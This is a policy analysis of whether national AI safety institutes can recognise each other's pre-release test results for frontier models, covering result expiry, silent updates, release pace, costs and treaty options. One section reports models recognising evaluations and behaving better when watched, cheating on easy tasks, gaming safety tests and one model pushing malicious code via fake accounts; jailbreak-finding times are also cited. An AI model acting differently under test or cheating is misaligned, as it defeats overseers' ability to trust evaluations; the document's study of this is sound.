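If a company replaces the filter that blocks dangerous requests, earlier tests of the model's underlying skills still hold, but earlier tests of its safeguards do not. According to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal (general-purpose) jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours, roughly 40 times as long, for a later one. A foreign ministry that still relied on the older result would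 badly underrate the newer safeguards. If a company instead loosened a filter, for instance because it blocked too many harmless requests, the old result would overstate the protection.

The institute counts discoveries made outside the company as a reason to test again, even though the model has not changed. For example, someone may publish a jailbreak, or better software for running a model as an agent.

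A finding that a model can do something stays valid longer than a finding that it cannot. If a model solved 14 of 40 break-in tasks in March, the same weights with the same tools can presumably still solve about 14 in June. The 26 failures are much weaker evidence by then, because a new tool or a better prompt may let the model solve some of those tasks.

### Changes that outsiders cannot see

A receiving institute also needs to know whether a change has happened. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models for others. They call a change silent if it materially affects users' experience and the company does not disclose it.

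All nine developers gave their models dated or numbered version names, but only two published a central list showing which dated version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently stood for. DeepSeek kept using the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests was the one in the company's safety report. Six also restricted benchmarking or competitive use in their terms of service, which could discourage independent tests.

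Abraham and Bucknall used only public documents and ordinary access, so they could not tell how often silent updates occur. An institute with a private agreement may learn more. But a regulator that has received a foreign test result for a model has no check as simple as the one available to a European importer of American tablets, who can send a batch to a laboratory.

Institutes could state in advance which events end a result's validity. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a change in capabilities, a measurable drift in behavior, or the replacement of a component should trigger disclosure or a new test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds triggers that concern the test itself, such as contamination (test questions leaking into a model's training data). An expiry date would be easier to enforce than a list of triggers, but it would have to fall soon after the test.

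### The pace in late 2026

The table's dates come from *Results*, a public list kept by ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3. They can be some days later than a model's release. The table omits several models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

| Company | Models and listing dates, 2026 | Days between listings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 (2 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), GPT-6.2 (17 November) | 55, 27, 49 |
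| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (9 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 45, 39, 21, 48 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 August), Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), Gemini 4 Argon (13 October), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November) | 20, 41, 28 |

OpenAI averaged about 44 days between model listings. ICH took from June 2019 to January 2025 to revise its guideline on clinical trials. At OpenAI's pace, a developer would release about 45 models in that time. The AI institutes work faster than ICH. The Network published its guidance on automated tests six months after NIST opened the underlying draft for comment, though the guidance left out the harder kinds of test.

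Tests also become outdated quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March, people could solve every game and leading AI models scored below 1 percent. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent in July, GPT-6 scored 99.95 percent in early September and GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent in November.

OpenAI's high scores come from a setup adapted to its models, which keeps their reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, about 37 points lower, on ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that ARC Prize defends a single setup without company-specific settings as the fair way to compare models. That is a good reason to rank models on the standard setup, but the score on the company's own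 settings is more useful to a government that wants to know what customers can do with a model.

Security tests show the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent on ExploitBench, which tests skill at exploiting software flaws, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent about two months later, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. The UK institute has built progressively harder cyberattack tests since 2023, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and a newer Mythos model has since completed all of the institute's attack simulations.

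In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyberattack capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models then substantially exceeded the new trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Capability would grow about 2.8-fold in a year on the older estimate and about 5.9-fold on the newer one. At either rate, a year-old finding that the best models posed little danger would be of almost no use.

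Once a model answers every question correctly, the test can no longer measure how far its skill extends, and two models with perfect scores may differ greatly in ability. If an agreement named particular tests, someone would need to replace them every few months.

### When a model suspects a test

A safety result is useful abroad only if the model behaves in ordinary use roughly as it did in the test. In December 2026, the UK institute found that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The institute's researchers also track whether overseers can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some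 faster than they had expected.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, so testers cannot tell whether its good behavior is normal. This matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. Tests of what a model can do are less affected, because a model that solves a break-in task has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test.

The evidence is mixed on how much, and in which direction, models' behavior changes between tests and real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with their behavior in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised or lowered its score substantially, depending on whether the description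 was correct.

A small experiment on a newer model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that was easy to cheat on, with and without a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1, which ARC Prize had listed ten weeks earlier, cheated 57 percent of the time without the line and 53 percent with it. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

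Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. It found them in 43 percent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for barely estimating how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

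Even people who have studied the same models disagree about what a good result means. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British test, newer Claude models behaved better in similar tests. Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A third country that received only the scores could not tell which explanation was right.

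A receiving institute cannot correct foreign safety scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each, because the right correction could differ for each model and might even be an increase. Sharing test tasks could also make scores less reliable. If ten institutes use the same tasks, more people handle them, which makes the tasks more likely to end up in training data and later models more likely to recognize them.

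### Recognizing something slower than a model

Supporters of recognition have a good reply to most of this, that governments could share testing methods instead of recognizing results for individual models. The rule that testers should tune on one set of tasks and report on another, for example, will be as sound for next year's models as for this year's. The UK institute has already begun some of this sharing. According to UK AISI's list of announcements, it agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and work on best practice with its Australian counterpart, and in June it released more of its testing software to the public.

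Governments could also recognize a tester for a defined subject, as the 1998 agreement did with its lists of accepted bodies. A competent cybersecurity team will probably still be competent four models later if it keeps writing harder tests. Reviewers would have to check how the team replaces its tests as well as how it runs them.

A company's safety process also changes more slowly than its models. Device regulators already share audits of a manufacturer's quality system and review the products separately. Outsiders can grade AI companies' safety frameworks in some detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0 percent on the frequency of evaluations because the company had set no fixed interval for repeating them, either in months or in growth of the computing power used for training. The company said only that it "typically" repeats evaluations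 as a model nears or completes training. One shared audit could find such a gap for several countries, but it would not show whether the latest model can help make a weapon.

Regulators also have some practice in approving changes before they happen. Medical software that uses AI may keep learning after it goes on sale, and a full reassessment after every adjustment would be impractical. The FDA and IMDRF have therefore published guidance on "predetermined change control plans". Under the IMDRF guidance, a manufacturer should describe the planned changes, how new data will lead to them, how it will keep checking performance and how it will manage the risks. Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified at the original one.

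*Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the EU's medical device law lacks the AI Act's exemption from reassessment, and that a manufacturer must tell its notified body about any change that may affect safety or performance. Two EU advisory groups recommend reading the device law in line with the AI Act, but their guidance is not binding, and notified bodies that fear being sued may keep reassessing devices. The firm expects the exemption to cover only gradual changes that leave a device's function and purpose much the same.

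A similar plan could work for parts of a frontier model's product. A developer and an institute might agree that the developer can update its filters every week if it reruns an agreed set of jailbreak attempts each time and sends the institute the logs. Foreign institutes could then treat the safeguard result as current without testing again. But such a plan could hardly cover the step from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, which raised the ExploitBench score from 78.5 to 100 percent. It also works best where someone has the power to withhold approval. The UK and US institutes don't approve models, so they could write such a plan only into a voluntary access agreement.

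Frequent releases also strengthen the case for recognition, because each new model adds to the cost of testing separately. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to run GPT-6 Astra through ARC-AGI-3 on the standard setup. If all ten members of the Network ran one test at that price on each of the four OpenAI models in the table, they would spend about $1.04 million, against $104,000 if one member ran it for all. Expert testers probably cost more than computing, because they are scarce and a deep test can occupy them for weeks.

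Accepting another institute's test result saves work only briefly, however, because the model may soon be out of date. Renegotiating an agreement for each model would hardly be worth officials' time, but an agreement that covered a tester's future results could save work with every release.

### Three institutes and one model

In the invented case, suppose that the home institute, the foreign regulator and the small institute have all adopted one shared test. The company gives access to its model 30 days before release and replaces the model two months after release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a US government review window of the same length. Counting from the start of access, release falls on day 30 and replacement on day 90.

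The UK institute estimates that a light automated test takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and the report, and that a standard test with some manual work takes another one to two weeks. Three weeks is a reasonable middle estimate for both. The table compares an arrangement in which all three institutes test in turn with one in which the home institute tests and the other two spend five days reading its report and logs.

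| Institute | Result ready if each tests in turn | Days of the model's life left | Result ready if two rely on the home report | Days of the model's life left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home institute | Day 21 | 60 | Day 21 | 60 |
| Regulator | Day 42 | 48 | Day 26 | 60 |
| Small institute | Day 63 | 27 | Day 26 | 60 |

If the institutes test in turn, the regulator is 12 days too late for the model's release, and the small institute is too late for more than half of the model's time on sale. By day 60 the company is offering access to the successor, so the home institute can start testing the new model while the small institute is still finishing its report on the old one.

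A worrying early result makes the delay much longer if it leads to deeper tests. The UK institute's deepest tests, which use full teams of outside experts, can take several weeks. If each institute spends four extra weeks on such a test, the home institute finishes on day 49, the regulator on day 98 and the small institute on day 147. The regulator then finishes eight days after the company has replaced the model. If the regulator and the small institute read the home institute's report instead, they have their answer on day 54, 36 days before the model is replaced.

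All three institutes could also test at once and finish on day 21. The company would then have to support three teams during the same few weeks, and the small institute's four testers would have to run everything themselves.

If all three governments rely on one run, a fault like the one that lowered Singapore's mathematics score could affect them all. The regulator could guard against this by rerunning a sample of the tasks. If the rerun took two days on top of the five for reading, the regulator would finish on day 28, still before the release.

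## Arguments for and against building recognition from below

An institute that reads a colleague's report instead of repeating the test can save weeks on every model. Supporters of the bottom-up route expect savings like this to draw the institutes toward recognition without a treaty. Parts of their argument appear in several works, and put together it goes like this:

1. Several national institutes test the same models separately.
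2. The repeated tests waste the time of scarce experts and of the companies.
3. Staff who test together come to trust each other's work.
4. Institutes that trust each other begin to rely on each other's results.
5. Governments turn that habit into formal recognition.

Scale AI and CSIS have both pointed to the cost of duplicate testing, and Thurnherr and colleagues want the UK institute and the EU AI Office to recognize each other's results. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge goes furthest, suggesting in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that an international agency could grow out of the institutes' cooperation, though it might take decades. Belfield expects the first arrangements to create pressure to close loopholes, align standards and stop free-riding.

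In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) thinks free-riding will be harder to stop. The paper is about preparing for AI accidents, but its reasoning also applies to testing. Everyone benefits from preparation, while the burden falls on whoever slows development, limits a release or pays for standby capacity. Each participant therefore has a reason to wait for the others unless an institution can check and enforce promises. Mengesha still thinks a weak arrangement can be better than none.

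### From duplicate tests to formal recognition

Institutes duplicate less testing today than the argument implies. Most of the public record of testing before release comes from the British and American institutes, which have often looked at different things. If a test takes 21 days and reading a report takes 5, as estimated earlier, each institute that reads instead of testing saves 16 days. The total saving is 16 days if two institutes would otherwise test a model, and 144 days if ten would. The economic case therefore depends on how many governments start testing or requiring tests.

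Joint work seems to build trust among the people who do it, as it did for the FDA's staff when they watched European audits. Mengesha worries that building trust this way takes too long. Other fields did it over decades of practice, and learning by doing is a bad plan when failures may be severe and leave little time to respond. This concern applies more to handling accidents than to testing, since institutes can practice testing on models already on the market.

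A bigger problem is that trust among testers does not bind their governments. Staff at the British and American institutes may have trusted each other completely after more than two years as partners, but the White House still asked companies to keep new models from the British testers.

Even if an institute fully trusts a score, it may not know what the other government will do with it. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When the players are unsure where the threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. The Network has not set any thresholds. Mengesha proposes a register in which companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios.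 AI institutes could use a similar register. In the invented case, the regulator might announce that it will open an inquiry if the home institute reports more than 20 solved break-in tasks out of 40, so the home institute would know what its report could lead to.

An institute can also come to rely on another because it needs to, without years of joint testing. Egypt's medicines regulator relied heavily on others without belonging to ICH, and Norway may follow a similar path in AI. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reported that Norway's digitalization minister and the British AI minister signed a letter of intent in Oslo on 12 November 2026. AI Norway, a hub within the country's digitalization agency, will seek closer cooperation with the UK institute on testing models and judging their risks. The letter is not binding, but the two governments plan to follow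 it with a detailed memorandum. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers computing power, defense and international governance, so AI testing is one part of wider cooperation between the two allies.

The move from reliance to formal recognition is the least certain step. Governments would have to act, and perhaps legislatures too, as Congress did before the medicines annex could work. Institutes would also gain little, because one that already relies on a partner's reports has most of the savings, and recognition mainly adds a promise not to test again. That promise matters most to companies, which would otherwise face the second test, so they are more likely than institutes to push for formal recognition.

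### Who gains and who pays

Companies have an interest in a single test, but Mengesha points out that they also gain from vagueness, because unclear commitments preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A company may welcome a shared test as long as nobody has decided which score would delay a release.

Smaller countries mostly want expertise. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in consultations for the UN's dialogue on AI governance, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. Joint testing would build smaller countries' capacity better than recognition would, though it would save less work.

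After the US government held back Claude Fable 5, many countries in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to participants in the Brookings discussion. For these countries, permission to use a model may matter more than another country's report about it.

The leading institutes have the least obvious reason to take part, since they would do most of the testing. But the UK institute writes its reports for British ministers anyway, so it loses little by sharing them with partner institutes except some secrecy and perhaps some of the companies' goodwill. The partners' free-riding is tolerable unless they stop training their own testers and Britain later cuts the institute's budget.

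The UK institute might also gain bargaining power. A company that refuses it access today offends one government. If a dozen governments used the institute's reports, refusing would hurt the company more. This would work only if the company's own government did not object.

### What a government would give up

The most common objection is loss of control. A regulator that accepts a foreign result depends on people it does not employ, who may answer to politicians with other aims. How much control it loses depends largely on the terms. The revised medicines annex, for example, left the FDA several ways to refuse a European report. Norway would lose very little control by using British results, because it would not be giving up an established testing program. The loss would be larger for the EU AI Office, which has its own testers and powers.

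Companies might also look for the most lenient tester, as IT vendors allegedly did under the Common Criteria. AI institutes don't charge fees, so a lenient one wouldn't earn more. But where access is voluntary, a company can still choose its tester by deciding which institute to give access to. Governments could remove this choice by having each institute test all of its own country's models, but other countries would then have to trust each government to be strict with its own industry.

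Publishing results in a form that shows which institutes are strict would help. This works only when two institutes have tested the same model, which happens less often once institutes accept each other's tests. To keep some overlap, they could choose a few models at random each year for two institutes to test.

Duplicate tests also reduce the risk that a dangerous skill goes undetected. Suppose each institute has a one-in-five chance of missing such a skill. If three institutes test independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, compared with 20 percent if two of them accept the third's result.

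But institutes that share a method are not independent. Suppose half of that one-in-five chance comes from a flaw in the common method, which would mislead all three at once. Each institute then has a further chance of about 11 percent of missing the skill through a mistake of its own. The chance that all three miss it is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percent, even though each has run the entire test. In this example, about half of the protection disappears when the institutes harmonize their methods, before anyone has recognized a result. Repeating a partner's test in the same way therefore buys less safety than it seems to. A second institute would do better to accept the partner's score and spend its time on a different kind of test for the same danger. Thurnherr's warning about a research monoculture points the same way.

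If a model helps someone attack a hospital after a foreign institute found it harmless, the minister who accepted the finding will have to explain why nobody at home checked. Under reliance, the receiving authority stays accountable for its decision, which gives it a reason to read the report carefully. Mutual recognition blurs that accountability, since each side can blame the other. Testing at home does not remove the risk of blame, because the domestic institute might have missed the same dangerous capability.

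Testers already protect themselves by qualifying their results, as the British and American institutes did when they called their joint findings preliminary. This caution is honest, given the state of the science, but a government can hardly treat a foreign result as final when the institute that produced it calls it preliminary.

### A new international body

Many governments want something more than cooperation among institutes. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a statement, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Norway's prime minister heads the list, followed by Finland's president and prime minister. The leaders make three requests:

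- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and "trusted evaluation".
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

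The Dutch government published the call a day later with 21 signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain may not be opposed, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. By early November about 30 countries had signed, according to the Slovak outlet Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

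A world body could serve countries with no testers, and its members could agree on thresholds, neither of which the Network has tried. A single official test would also remove the need for recognition among its members. Its weakness is that the governments of the two countries with the most advanced developers are outside it. Without American consent, it would have to ask companies for access, as the UK institute does. However, its backers include the European Commission, which already has the power to demand access to models sold in the EU.

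Participants in the Brookings discussion expected little of substance from the UN General Assembly in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues. One thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions. The UN's dialogue on AI governance also has a mandate for only one more meeting.

Yet the call could help the bottom-up route more than it competes with it. If the signers made testing before release mandatory at home, each would have a legal requirement that a foreign result could satisfy, which most of them now lack. Twenty national tests of one model would also duplicate work, which recognition is supposed to prevent. On the earlier estimate, relying on a single test would then save 19 × 16, or 304, days of testers' work per model. It is unclear whether the leaders meant to call for national requirements, because they address the request for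 mandatory testing to companies and don't say who would enforce it.

### A treaty that certifies countries

Belfield's plan goes beyond an agency and borrows from nuclear energy. Belfield mentions the pharmaceutical industry only in passing, as one of several industries with comparable controls. Mengesha draws on nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure. Both focus more on preventing and handling disasters than on how regulators share routine work, which is where medicines regulation offers the most lessons.

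Under the plan, national laws would first require companies to notify their government before a very large training run, protect the model from theft, report on large data centers and share safety test results. In time, regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorize a release. An international agency, growing out of the Network and the AI summits, would set common safeguards and check that countries follow them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certified regime could not import the most advanced AI chips.

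The threat of losing chips gives governments a reason to join that the Network does not offer. The threat may be enforceable, because many steps in making these chips can each be done by only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each item on the control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Certification would also resemble what the FDA did with European inspectorates, except that the certifying agency would judge a country's whole system for regulating frontier models.

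The United States and its allies would have to agree to use their chip controls this way and to accept inspections of their own companies. Excluded countries could suspect that certification depended on politics. Belfield also concedes that the plan makes less sense if developers find much better algorithms or can spread training over many sites, because controlling chips would then reveal and prevent less. The nuclear regime took decades to build, and Belfield expects this one to take similarly long.

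### One large market

A government with a big enough market can set rules without anyone else's agreement. Companies that want to sell in the EU have to follow the AI Act, and some will find it cheaper to follow it everywhere than to keep two sets of procedures. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. Its main advantage over the other routes is that the law already exists and carries fines.

But the AI Act leaves most testing to the companies, so other countries would get more European paperwork than test results. They would also have no vote on changes to the Act, just as Britain has no vote on the device rules behind the CE mark. A company can also release a model in Europe later than elsewhere, or not release it there at all.

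American states mix the two approaches. California requires public reporting on four categories of risk, and it has coordinated with New York on how to define an AI incident, according to the Brookings summary. They harmonized the definition without a federal law, although both states share the federal constitution and deal with the same companies.

### Standards bodies

Most international product standards come from private organizations such as ISO and the IEC, in which each national delegation has one vote. Their standards are voluntary, but they can become binding when a law refers to them. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, considers these two bodies the most active in AI but notes that they work slowly, typically revise a standard every five years, and sell access to most of their texts. A small institute may therefore have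 to pay to read the method it is supposed to follow.

Fort suggests that the institutes take part in standard-setting through three groupings of countries, and rates how each would perform.

| Countries involved | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers of the 2024 Seoul statement | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
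| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signers | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

The groupings can operate side by side, and Fort thinks institutes that belong to all of them could keep the results consistent. The ratings are judgments rather than measured results. The suggestion that like-minded countries should agree on thresholds now looks optimistic, since the Network, which is close to Fort's first grouping, has avoided setting them. Europe's standards bodies have moved more slowly than the law they are meant to support. The Brookings participants counted approval of the European AI committee's first standard among the summer's successes, nearly a year after the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect.

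### Accredited private testers

Participants in the Brookings discussion generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators besides the AI institutes. Private firms can hire faster than governments, and several regulators could use one firm's report, as medical device regulators do in their single audit program. A private tester also doesn't represent a government, so a company may find it easier to accept one tester for several markets.

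An old objection to private testing is that the company pays the firm that tests its model. The usual answer is accreditation, in which an official body checks that a tester is competent and independent. Governments would still have to accept each other's judgment about which firms are good enough, but that is a smaller problem, because officials would review a few dozen firms every few years instead of arguing about each model.

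Private testers would also struggle to test models on the most dangerous subjects. Few governments would give a commercial firm classified material on nerve agents, or accept a foreign firm's assurance that a model cannot provide useful information about them. The public institutes would probably keep that work.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 political leaders and company executives signed a declaration in Paris that gives the Network a role. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

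The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists fewer states, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society signers, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The declaration was still open for signature. Google, Meta and xAI are on neither list.

The signers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared standards, tools and methods. They focus on the risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI. They think the Network can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible" across regions. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository that could hold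 test protocols, benchmarking tools and results.

The promise on format is the most useful of these for recognition. It covers the companies as well as the governments, so a reader could compare OpenAI's own results with the UK institute's. It is also ambitious, because the Network's members disagreed that year about how flexible a template for test reports should be. But the word "non-sensitive" excludes a lot, because the signers care most about weapons and cyberattacks, where the details are the most dangerous to publish.

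The companies' other commitments are weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where appropriate and proportionate, in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which would let a company continue its current practices. The leaders behind the September call had asked for mandatory testing before release. The Paris text sets no deadlines and does not commit signers to accept each other's test results.

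The next table compares the Network's members with the signatories on the first list for the September call and on the Dutch list for the Paris Declaration. Others may have signed since.

| Network member | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes, through the Commission | No, though three member states signed |
| France | No | Yes |
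| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

Eight of the ten members supported at least one of the two documents, but only Canada supported both. The UK, which coordinates the Network, supported the softer text, while the Commission, the member with the strongest legal powers, supported the one that calls for mandatory testing. The members seem to agree that common evaluation is good but disagree on whether it should be mandatory for companies.

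### The United States and China

The United States is absent from both documents, though the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in Paris partly make up for this. But the companies can keep their promises only as far as their government allows, as the British testers found in September.

China is outside the Network and signed neither text. It has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Speakers at the Brookings discussion said the project had few clear commitments and noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. They also thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents, the subject of the Network's next guidance. Two different sets of agent tests would make recognition between the blocs very hard.

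The US and Chinese governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, calls this gap remarkable given the pace of AI and the number of incidents, and thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, is warier in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Kimmel recalls that earlier talks turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues, and that Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

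Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. At the White House in September, they agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. Analysts told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that they saw a shared risk but also looming competition. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

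On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

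Exchanging best practices is a very mild form of harmonization, and neither side has suggested accepting the other's test results. The incident channel fits Fort's view that Washington and Beijing should start with plans for responding to incidents, which require less trust than accepting test results. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an Oxford report, lists some older common ground to build on, including the Bletchley Declaration, joint UN resolutions and an agreement to limit the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons.

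For now, the Network's members can partly manage without Chinese cooperation, because Chinese companies have released many of their models openly and any institute can download and test them. But participants in the Brookings discussion noticed that commercial pressure was pushing Chinese developers toward staged releases and a mix of open and closed models. The more models these developers keep closed, the more an institute in London or Singapore will need either their consent to test before release or a Chinese test result it has reason to believe.
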